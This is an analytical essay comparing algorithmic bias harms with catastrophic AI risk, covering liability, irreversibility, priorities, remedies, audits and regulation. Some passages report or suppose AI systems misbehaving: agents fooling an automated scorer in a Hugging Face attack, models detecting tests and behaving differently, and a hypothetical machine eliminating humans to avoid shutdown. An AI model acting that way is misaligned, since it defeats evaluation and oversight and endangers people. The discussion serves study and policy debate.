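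Few individuals faced consequences. Bill Shorten (2021), then an opposition politician, complained that no minister had lost a job over Robodebt, whereas the Dutch government had resigned. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended changing the law so that officials could investigate former heads of agencies. Taxpayers funded the refunds and settlement, so the threat of having to pay them gave officials little reason to be careful.

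Liability has an advantage with companies because their owners bear the losses. If courts made the company in the earlier example pay for all the damage instead of a fifth, its expected benefit from delay would rise from $1 billion to $5 billion, and it would wait. For this to work, the company has to expect to lose in court, and the law has to hold the developer liable as well as the customer who ran the agent. Otherwise the developer may pay nothing, as happened with the supplier of Arkansas's algorithm when the state paid the whole settlement.

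Liability deters too little when the damage would exceed what a company can pay. If a delay cut the chance of $10 trillion in damage by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $10 billion to society. But a company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so the delay is worth at most $0.5 billion to its owners. They will not spend $2 billion on it, however strict the law is. Liability can make laboratories more careful about break-ins, leaks and other harms that a court can put a price on, but it has the least effect on the largest harms, and no effect on harms that would leave nobody alive to sue.

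## Does the difference in stakes undo the comparison?

Someone can lose a job, a benefit or medical care because of a biased score, while an AI catastrophe could kill everyone. This difference in size alone doesn't settle whether the harms have the same causes or whether they deserve equal priority, two questions that people often confuse.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives an example of how questions about stakes and causes get mixed up. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind Gender Shades, because hers are not "existentially serious." Hinton was comparing the stakes, and someone could agree with him and still believe that both kinds of harm begin with the same mistakes.

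Which harm should come first depends on how much harm the next dollar or hour of work would prevent. That depends on the harm's size, its probability, and whether anyone knows how to reduce it, so the larger harm does not automatically take priority. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, writing about extinction risk in Noema in 2023, point out that governments spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes because a strike is unlikely and other problems are more pressing.

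### When there is no second attempt

Irreversibility is a more serious difference than size. Researchers found the famous bias harms after deployment, measured them and persuaded some owners to fix them. Two face-software companies, for example, nearly closed the gap between groups within months. But this kind of learning requires people who survive the failure and can still change the system. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, calls a true existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history." After one, nobody could correct the system.

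Suppose, for illustration, that each new AI model has a 1% chance of a serious failure. Over fifty releases, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. After a bias scandal, the developer can correct the fault and later models may be better for it, but after a permanent loss of control there may be no later models that people can correct. Fifty safe releases in a row would also be weak reassurance, because at this level of risk they would happen about 60% of the time.

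A loss of control over AI may be irreversible, which undermines the idea that society will learn to manage dangerous AI by trial and error, as it has partly done with biased AI. This does not show that the causes differ. If developers tend to choose bad targets and notice only afterwards, that habit is more dangerous when they may be unable to correct the mistake. Bias cases are therefore a poor guide to how people would recover from a loss of control, but they can still be evidence about how developers make mistakes.

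### Bias harms that nobody reversed

The objection also makes the record on bias sound better than it is. In The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023), Joy Buolamwini, the other researcher behind Gender Shades, talks about people police falsely arrested because of AI. A more accurate program can prevent the next false arrest but cannot undo theirs. The patients the hospital tool passed over lost months or years of extra care. Most organizations that gave up harmful algorithms after public campaigns did not correct their old decisions.

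Irreversible harm is not unique to advanced AI. A permanent loss of control would be different because people would also lose the ability to fix the fault.

Even where people could correct biased systems, they often did so slowly. Dutch agencies were still using discriminatory algorithms years after the benefits scandal brought down the government. Organizations that learn this slowly from repeated failures are unlikely to do well at a task they must get right the first time. The poor record on bias therefore somewhat supports the fear of catastrophe, even though the two kinds of failure differ in whether people can recover.

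### Would there be a warning?

If smaller failures come first, people may be able to learn from them. Richards and colleagues argue that humanity would pass several "checkpoints" on the way to extinction by a rogue AI. They write that species have wiped out others by competing for their resources, hunting or over-consuming them, or changing their environment. AI systems cannot do any of these on their own because people supply their electricity, chips and maintenance. To operate without people, an AI would need automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories. To wipe people out, it might need control of weapons of mass destruction. People would have to build most of this first, and they could stop at any stage.

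If a rogue AI would need people to run its power plants, that is a good reason to doubt that it could cause extinction overnight. It is a weaker reason to doubt loss of control, because the AI could depend on people without leaving them in charge. That dependence also gives people a chance to stop before they fully automate the economy, but this helps only if they are willing to stop, and many of the steps toward automation would be profitable.

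The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports the idea that warnings will come, because people shut the agents out and studied what had happened. But those agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. Agents that tried to hide from people might give a much weaker warning, or none.

People may also disagree about what counts as a warning, as OpenAI and one investigator did about this attack. A British House of Lords committee considered catastrophic risks less likely than near-term ones but could not rule them out, and it noted a lack of early-warning indicators, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Without agreed indicators, a company can explain away almost any single incident.

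### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

The irreversibility objection assumes what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, that an abrupt, large-scale event would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The usual example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips. The machine seizes resources to make more of them and eliminates humans so that they can't switch it off. A single system starts the disruption, which spreads quickly because finance, industry and communications are closely connected. Each resource the machine gains makes it better at gaining others, and nothing counteracts the disruption.

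Kasirzadeh proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many different AI systems cause smaller disruptions, each mainly affecting particular parts of society. These disruptions interact and gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER." MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.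 Markets crash, riots break out, and people no longer trust official information enough to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

Bias falls under rights infringement in this scenario, where governments and companies use AI for discriminatory profiling and unjustified scrutiny, much as the Dutch tax administration did. Bias cases bear more directly on the accumulative hypothesis because a biased system can be one of the disruptions, so a classifier need not resemble a superintelligent agent. But as in the slow-moving catastrophe that Boudreaux describes, the link is that bias helps cause the catastrophe, not that the two share a root cause.

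A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how a small contribution could matter. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and survives any shock smaller than its current total. AI-driven disruptions remove 6 points a year, and it regains 4. After 25 years it has 50 points left, and a shock of 60 destroys it. If biased systems had caused half a point of the yearly damage, removing them at the start would have left the society with 62.5 points, enough to survive. A similarly small improvement elsewhere, such as in the security of power grids, would also have prevented the collapse.

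Kasirzadeh's scenario shows how a gradual catastrophe might happen, but not how likely it is. Discrimination plays a minor part in it, and she notes that not all social risks have existential implications. She also considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. But the pandemic also showed that connected societies can recover from a severe shock. She suggests testing and refining her hypothesis with computer simulations.

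A gradual catastrophe would give people more chances to learn from their mistakes. They could correct one disruption after another, and their experience with biased systems would help. But nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so each uncorrected harm could seem tolerable until it was too late.

### Pathways from systems that already exist

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, also look for routes to catastrophe that don't require a superintelligent machine. They use Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end humanity directly but could push countries to develop or use weapons that would.

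In one of their pathways, governments believe they are in an AI arms race, so they may cooperate less with each other, skip safety precautions and invest in autonomous weapons. That could raise the risk of war and take resources away from work on other dangers. Another pathway involves large technology companies that governments struggle to regulate. In 2021, when Australia proposed making platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

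Facial recognition and predictive policing also give governments more knowledge of individuals and more power over them. At the extreme, this could contribute to a lasting dystopia, which Ord's definition of existential risk includes even if nobody dies.

The same technologies appear in many bias cases, but for a different reason. Facial analysis software that often fails on dark-skinned women is unfair to them, but also less effective at watching them. Better training data would reduce the unfairness and make the surveillance more powerful. So a present system can contribute to existential risk by working well, and removing its bias might even add to the danger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a reasonable case that these pathways exist, though they call many of the steps only "conceivable" and do not estimate how much each one adds to the risk.

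### Can a social harm simply be scaled up?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the stronger claim that many catastrophic risks are "scaled up" versions of harms that researchers on social problems already study. For example, a system that helped a small group take political power permanently would do on a larger scale what present systems do when they distort democratic debate. They also point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason: both are in the text the models learned from.

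The language-model example convincingly explains where the outputs come from. But increasing the scale of a harm can turn it into a different kind of harm. If someone manipulates voters in one election, courts, journalists and the next election may still correct the result. Voters lose those means of correction if the same person manipulates every election and also controls the courts and newspapers. Kasirzadeh describes similar thresholds in complex systems and compares them to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

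The scaling claim applies best to cases where people misuse AI or where AI gradually weakens institutions. It applies little to agents that escape control, because a classifier would not resist correction no matter how many people it scored.

### Who should come first?

Even if every harm had the same cause, people would still have to decide what to work on first. Buolamwini thinks the priority should be people AI has already hurt. She calls them "the excoded" and says the existential risk she worries about is the risk of becoming one of them. In an October 2023 essay, she objected that treating hypothetical catastrophes as more important than existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention." She also worries about large-scale harms, including those from lethal autonomous weapons, and believes solving immediate problems is essential to dealing with later ones.

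Several organizations share her position. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) describes a letter about the government's new AI Safety Institute from the American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla and other groups to the US commerce secretary. The groups insisted that work on theoretical risks has to begin with the ways AI is hurting people today.

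One argument for this order is that present harms are certain, and another concerns justice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that proposals for accountability aim mainly at justice for people AI has harmed rather than at reducing future harm. If police jail a man because of a faulty match, he has a claim on them that doesn't depend on how many other people are at risk. A larger danger elsewhere may be a reason to spend money on preventing it, but it doesn't cancel what the police owe him.

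Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, reach a different conclusion. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen summarize Bostrom's argument that even a very small reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe has enormous expected value, because the catastrophe would affect everyone alive and all the generations who might have followed.

In an invented example, a project to fix biased medical software would certainly save 1,000 lives, and a research project of the same cost would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the research would save 8,000 lives on average, or 108,000 if 100 billion future people also count. If the reduction is only one in 100 million, those averages fall to 80 and 1,080. The choice depends on a probability that nobody can measure well and on whether possible people count as much as actual ones.

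Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the punishment for disbelief might be infinite. If extinction were infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero would outweigh every other problem, and discussing priorities would be pointless. This is a good objection to arguments that use infinities or vanishingly small probabilities, but it has less force if the danger is fairly likely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the coming century at one in ten. Even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone would mean 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, without counting future generations. Much of the dispute about priorities is therefore about how likely such a catastrophe is.

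### Do warnings of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Buolamwini's worry about resources and attention is a form of the distraction argument, which is partly empirical. Richards and colleagues add that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to gather around the same problems. The most careful test of part of the distraction argument is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports the University of Zurich experiments on catastrophic headlines.

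Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned people to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be, although not every experiment included all three questions.

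The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points. They should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. In the third experiment, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them.

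One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop. The evidence therefore counts against a strong and consistent effect on the public but doesn't rule out a small one.

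*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* draws a broader conclusion, treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the finding is evidence against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

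The ratings could not settle those questions. A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about bias, but a foundation that gives a million dollars to one project cannot give the same million to another. Reading five headlines is also very different from being exposed to years of news coverage and lobbying.

The evidence from 2023 is mixed on whether talk of extinction drew money and policy attention away from present harms. In August, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. The US government's executive order on AI in October covered bias, privacy and job losses. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Nobody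 knows how much money and attention present harms would have received if there had been less talk of extinction.

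## Do the same remedies work on both?

Some remedies help with both biased classifiers and dangerous agents, especially methods for editing a model's internal workings and rules that let outsiders check a company's claims. Others help with only one problem. Comparing error rates between groups would not stop an agent from escaping control, and keeping a model off the internet would not help patients overlooked because of a biased score.

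Remedies can help test whether biased classifiers and catastrophic AI risk share a root cause, because removing a shared cause should help with both. But a remedy that works on both is evidence of a shared cause only if it works by removing that cause. A fire door, for example, protects a building from fires with different causes, such as bad wiring or a cigarette.

### Christiano and Casper

In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (December 2022), Paul Christiano argued for keeping the two problems apart. At the time, he ran the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. He used "alignment" to mean the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designers want. He cared about it mainly because he put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 10–20%.

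He did not object to work on existing systems. ChatGPT often made up facts and defended them when users challenged it, and he thought research on such failures might help avert worse ones. But he feared that if companies used alignment techniques to make chatbots "extremely conservative and inoffensive," people who found those chatbots annoying might turn against alignment itself, including efforts to stop AI from killing everyone.

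Christiano also pointed out that alignment doesn't settle how a system ought to behave. If researchers solved the technical problem, each developer could decide for itself whether its model produces sexual content or comments on politics. The same reasoning applies to discrimination. An aligned hiring tool would favor men if its owner wanted it to, though it wouldn't do so by accident.

Stephen Casper called his answer "a reply but not an objection." He argued that tools and legal precedents would carry over, and that harms short of extinction matter in their own right. He also thought that laws on discriminatory AI could protect people from discrimination while also establishing definitions of harm, ways to seek redress and a bureaucracy that slows the release of all kinds of risky systems.

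Casper thought safety researchers were causing a bigger backlash by neglecting present problems. He had spoken to several people outside AI safety who sympathized with the field but felt it dismissed their work. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the engineers who build AI see many critics of bias as scolds, so safety researchers would have more influence if they kept their distance from those critics. No one in the discussion had data on which backlash was larger.

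In the discussion that followed, Christiano accepted most of Casper's claims but doubted that particular remedies would transfer. He thought that rules for catastrophic risk would look very different from rules for discrimination. His own research also made little sense as a response to existing failures, since he wanted to catch an AI that understands that people are testing it and behaves differently afterwards, which is not why self-driving cars crash. Casper replied that any misaligned model does something bad in some situation, and that a tool good enough to find such hidden faults should find ordinary ones too.

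### Labels, data and preference training

Changing the label removed most of the measured bias from the hospital tool that used cost as a proxy for illness. The equivalent for an agent is to reward the behavior the developer wants, and not just a result the agent could reach by cheating. This remedy best supports the shared-cause argument because it changes the bad target itself, although it is much harder to apply when nobody can reliably judge the work.

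Better data also helps with both problems, but in different ways. Companies presumably improved their face software by adding the kinds of faces it had rarely seen, which filled a gap in what it could recognize. OpenAI's researchers used a few hundred good examples to change how a model behaved, reversing the broad misalignment that bad training had caused.

Preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people like, can miss faults that raters don't notice, such as prejudice against a dialect. It can even create bias. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) lists studies in which hate speech filters, alignment training and methods for removing toxic language harmed Black and other racialized people, especially speakers of African American English. A filter can learn to treat ordinary features of a dialect as signs of abuse. In these cases a remedy for one harm caused another,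 which we would not expect if we simply assumed that the same remedies work on both.

### Editing what a model does with race

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether methods from alignment research could reduce bias in hiring. They asked language models which applicants should get an interview, based on 111 real résumés from information technology. They changed only the names, so that the same résumé seemed to come from a Black or white person, or a man or a woman. They also told the models not to discriminate, using four different sets of instructions.

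In a simple version of the test, the instructions worked. Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The gaps came back, reaching 12 percentage points. All of them favored Black over white applicants and women over men.

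| Models and conditions | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Four open models, simple test | Under 2 points |
| Mistral Small 24B (an open model), with details about Meta | 11 points |
| Three commercial models, with details about Meta, answering only yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| Commercial models, with details about Meta, reasoning before they answered | No measurable gap |
| Commercial models, reasoning first, with the top-10% rule added | The gap returned |
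| Four open models, after an internal edit | Below 2.5 points |

When Karvonen and Marks deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description of its culture, gaps of a similar size remained, so those phrases don't seem to explain the direction of the bias.

The internal edit changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text. Karvonen and Marks made the edit in four steps:

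1. They gave the model short invented cases that differed in the person's race or gender, and recorded its activations.
2. They averaged the activations for each group and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, in effect the model's internal scale for race or gender.
3. They found the midpoint between the two groups on that scale.
4. While the model read a real résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint and left everything else alone.

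For one scale, the edit is

new activation = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, with a length of 1, and v · u measures how far v lies along it. The number b is the midpoint. Suppose the average is 3 for white applicants and −1 for Black applicants, so that b is 1. An applicant at 2.4 and an applicant at −0.6 both move to 1, and the model has no difference left on this scale to act on. (These values are invented.)

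The edit usually cut the gap to less than one point. It also worked when the only clue to race was whether a person belonged to the alumni network of Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, or of Georgetown or Emory. It did so even though the researchers had found the direction using invented cases with stated races and typical names, not colleges. The edit slightly lowered most models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with drops ranging from 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points across all models.

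The experiment left out much of real hiring. The résumés came without detailed job descriptions, and the researchers considered only two races and two genders. They also edited only open models, because outsiders cannot change the activations of a commercial model. An employer using one would depend on its developer to make the edit.

Still, this is the best evidence for Casper's view of technical tools. Researchers had used similar edits to stop models from refusing requests or to make them more honest, and here one reduced discrimination where instructions had failed. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it made a comparable edit to suppress activity associated with recognizing a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. The same kind of tool can therefore help with both a hidden bias and a hidden change in behavior.

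But the edit does not remove a shared cause, because it blocks the model's use of race without changing whatever in its training led it to use race. It also requires researchers to know what they are looking for. They can easily write cases that differ only in an applicant's race and check the result by swapping names, but it is harder to collect examples of a secret aim that no one has yet seen.

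Karvonen and Marks also found a reason to distrust a remedy that both fields use, which is to read a model's stated reasoning. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Safety researchers rely on such reasoning to find out why agents misbehave. Karvonen and Marks suggest it may be more informative on hard tasks, where a model has to work through the steps, than on résumé screening, where a model can easily produce a plausible excuse.

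### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model, before putting it into full use. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* reports that city officials said in 2023 they were building a fair algorithm, after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down a Dutch government. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, Smart Check gave welfare applicants a risk score based on data such as their addresses, income, assets, family composition and earlier claims. Investigators would look more closely at applications with high scores.

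The city took more care than most. Officials consulted experts, tested for bias, added technical safeguards and asked for feedback from the people the program would affect, according to a 2025 MIT Technology Review story that the Pulitzer Center republished. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias either.

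Amsterdam revised Smart Check after tests showed that it was biased, then tried it on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). A consultant's blog post, The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, adds that Smart Check was a readable model with 15 inputs, none of them sensitive. According to the post, the model was at first unfair to migrants and men. After developers reweighted the data, making some past cases count for more in training, it was unfair to Dutch nationals and women. The correction may have gone too far, or the new applicants may have differed from those in the old records.

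Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought Smart Check could make the welfare system fairer and more efficient. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, thought it threatened recipients' rights in a way no technical adjustment could fix. The pilot supports de Zwart's doubts about this model but can't settle his broader claim, which is partly about whether a city should score its welfare applicants at all.

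Amsterdam applied several standard remedies for bias to Smart Check, a small, readable model, and they were not enough. Expecting them to control a system with billions of parameters would be optimistic. Running a limited trial, measuring the results and then stopping did work. Frontier developers can do the same, and they have sometimes paused voluntarily after bad results. But a capable agent, unlike Smart Check, might detect that it was in a trial.

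In Amsterdam, as in Karvonen and Marks's study, a correction that looked successful in development failed in more realistic conditions. This lesson about testing applies equally to an agent, even if the faults have different causes.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, where it should not be used and how well it performs, with separate results for groups such as darker-skinned women. A buyer who had seen such results for the products tested in Gender Shades would have known not to rely on their average accuracy.

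Frontier developers now publish longer documents called system cards. When OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023, it acknowledged model cards as an inspiration. System cards can cover bias, but much of their text is about dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and signs of deception. In their study of papers from both fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh place model cards alongside safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The remedy of making developers write down what they tested and found has spread from bias to catastrophic risk.

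Developers write their own cards and choose most of the tests, which is the main weakness of the cards in both fields. Outsiders could check a face classifier by buying access and submitting photographs, but they can't repeat a test on an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off unless the developer gives them access.

A developer may also publish a test result without acting on it. Frontier developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for when test results should lead a developer to add safeguards or hold a model back. Silva and Oduro report that most of these frameworks have no such threshold for discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it. So a company might report a racial bias and a dangerous cyber capability in the same document but commit to acting only on the cyber capability.

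### What happened to New York's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

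The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each race and gender category:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool recommends 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might use that ratio in a discrimination lawsuit.

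Few audits appeared. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so outsiders can't easily tell whether an employer without a report broke the law, decided that its tool was exempt or didn't use such a tool.

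The measurements have problems too. For tools that score candidates, the city compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 from each group score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 2% / 18%, or about 0.11.

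The rules also don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. A fair tool could still be part of an unfair process if managers ignored its recommendations for some applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to automate these audits, and in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* they describe further difficulties, including the reliability of the data and the range of groups the law covers.

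### Will rules for frontier models repeat the mistakes?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires transparency from developers of frontier models but does not require audits. Whether it works better than New York's law will depend on details like those that weakened that law, starting with who decides which companies are covered.

SB 53 improves on New York in this respect, because a large laboratory can't decide for itself that it is exempt. The law covers developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and places further duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The maximum penalty is also much higher, at $1 million per violation.

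But SB 53 leaves much of the content to companies. Large developers must write, publish and follow their own framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must report how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. New York at least requires every auditor to calculate the same ratio, however crude, while no comparable number exists for the risk of losing control of an agent.

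An auditor of a frontier model faces two further problems that New York's auditors do not. The city's rules call for historical data from a tool's actual use, but auditors can't wait for catastrophes to happen to collect it. An agent's behavior may also depend heavily on its instructions, tools and permissions, as it did in OpenAI's tests after the July attack on Hugging Face, so an audit of a model in one setting could be a poor guide to its behavior in another. New York left the scope of an audit vague for hiring tools, and the same vagueness would be more serious for frontier models.

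The European Union's AI Act handles the two problems separately. It classifies uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits as high-risk, and requires developers of systems for these uses to examine their training data for possible bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. It sets other duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk," and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

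The two sets overlap in their general duties to assess risks and document systems, but their specific duties differ. This is roughly what one would expect if both problems shared weak accountability but not technical faults. It isn't strong evidence, since lawmakers also had political reasons for their choices.

The separation also doesn't guarantee that either part works. Deman (2026) considers the Act ill-suited to preventing algorithmic discrimination, partly because its wording is ambiguous and it has a gap in how it covers bias that emerges later. Deman says the Act can reduce the risk by regulating biased systems, but existing equality law still has to determine what counts as discrimination.

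### Remedies that help with only one problem

Fairness metrics compare how a system treats different groups. They can show that a hospital tool requires Black patients to be sicker than other patients to qualify for care, but they reveal little about an agent that endangers everybody, because a system that killed all people with equal probability would have an impact ratio of 1, the score for equal treatment.

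An individual right of appeal requires a decision about a particular person and someone who can reverse it. It could restore a family's benefits, but it can't help people who have permanently lost control of an AI system. Even among benefit recipients, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it, according to research reported by the Max Planck Society.

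Conversely, containment could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face but not the harm from the hospital tool. Containment means limiting what a system can reach, for example by cutting it off from the internet. The hospital tool could have produced the same biased scores offline, and doctors and administrators would still have acted on them.

Compute thresholds, like those in California and the EU, apply to models trained with a lot of computing power. They make some sense for catastrophic risk, since the most capable models usually need the most compute, but they don't track bias. Robodebt only divided people's income by the number of fortnights, and an ordinary laptop could train the kind of interpretable model that matches COMPAS's accuracy. A regulator using a compute threshold to find discrimination would miss nearly all of the well-known cases.

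These failures are consistent with the reply that the two problems differ, but they don't refute the claim that the problems share some causes. Containment limits what an agent can do with a bad target. It doesn't transfer to classifiers because a classifier only predicts its target, so the later step that containment addresses exists in only one of the problems.

### Resilience to harms of any kind

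The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose an approach that doesn't depend on the two problems sharing a cause. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to adopt new technology and adapt to it. They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Ways to build resilience include better incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defenses against cyberattacks.

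Narayanan and Kapoor think many defenses belong outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email doesn't have the information to distinguish an advertising campaign from a scam, so they would rely more on email filters and other protections where the message arrives. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

Resilience is a sensible approach to harms that people can survive and correct. Hugging Face's removal of the intruding agents in July 2026 was an example. For victims of bias, resilience would mean finding the error quickly, compensating them and restoring what they had lost. Organizations have often failed to do this.

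The success of resilience would be little evidence for or against a shared cause, because resilience limits damage without removing whatever started it. It also works least well if the danger is a sudden and permanent loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that scenario speculative, so their case for resilience depends partly on their forecast of slow change. Someone who expects AI to become much more capable within a few years could support all their measures and also want containment.

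### Shared problems, separate research

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety and found that both fields study unclear explanations, misspecified requirements, weak benchmarks and systems that fail when conditions change. The two fields often use the same method for different purposes. For example, ethics researchers use autoencoders, a type of neural network that compresses data, to look for bias in what a model has learned, while safety researchers use them to look for concepts that people can interpret.

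The most striking overlap is in methods for learning what people value. Researchers in both fields ask people for their preferences, turn the answers into something a model can learn from, and check whether the model follows them. But ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose preferences should count, and improving the learning method cannot settle that question.

Only 163 of the papers engaged substantially with the other field or brought ideas from both together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted them into three groups:

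- 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without really connecting them.
- 59 did what they call critical bridging, which means addressing disagreements directly while building a common approach.
- 32 attacked the other field's assumptions or priorities.

None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness and adversarial resilience, a system's ability to keep working when someone tries to trick it. About 20% of the papers that ignored the other field did. At that rate, about 12 of the 59 would have. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a divide between normative work on values and governance and technical work on engineering models. Papers that engage with the other field mostly discuss the normative questions.

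They did not establish why. One likely reason is that engineers can make a model harder to trick without discussing what either field thinks about AI. A paper that does this would count as ignoring the other field even if its method reduced both bias and the risk of losing control. Robustness methods may therefore still transfer, even though zero bridging papers discuss robustness.

The sorting is somewhat uncertain. A language model scored the papers, and at first its scores agreed only moderately with those of the human researchers. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure is not a fully independent check.

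Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found neglected common ground in institutional remedies. Of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety, 13 discussed public oversight by bodies with the knowledge and authority to enforce rules. Only one of the 21 from AI ethics did, even though accountability is one of that field's main concerns. Roytburg and Miller offer another reason methods may spread slowly. In their network of papers and authors, 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, so cooperation depends on a small number of people.

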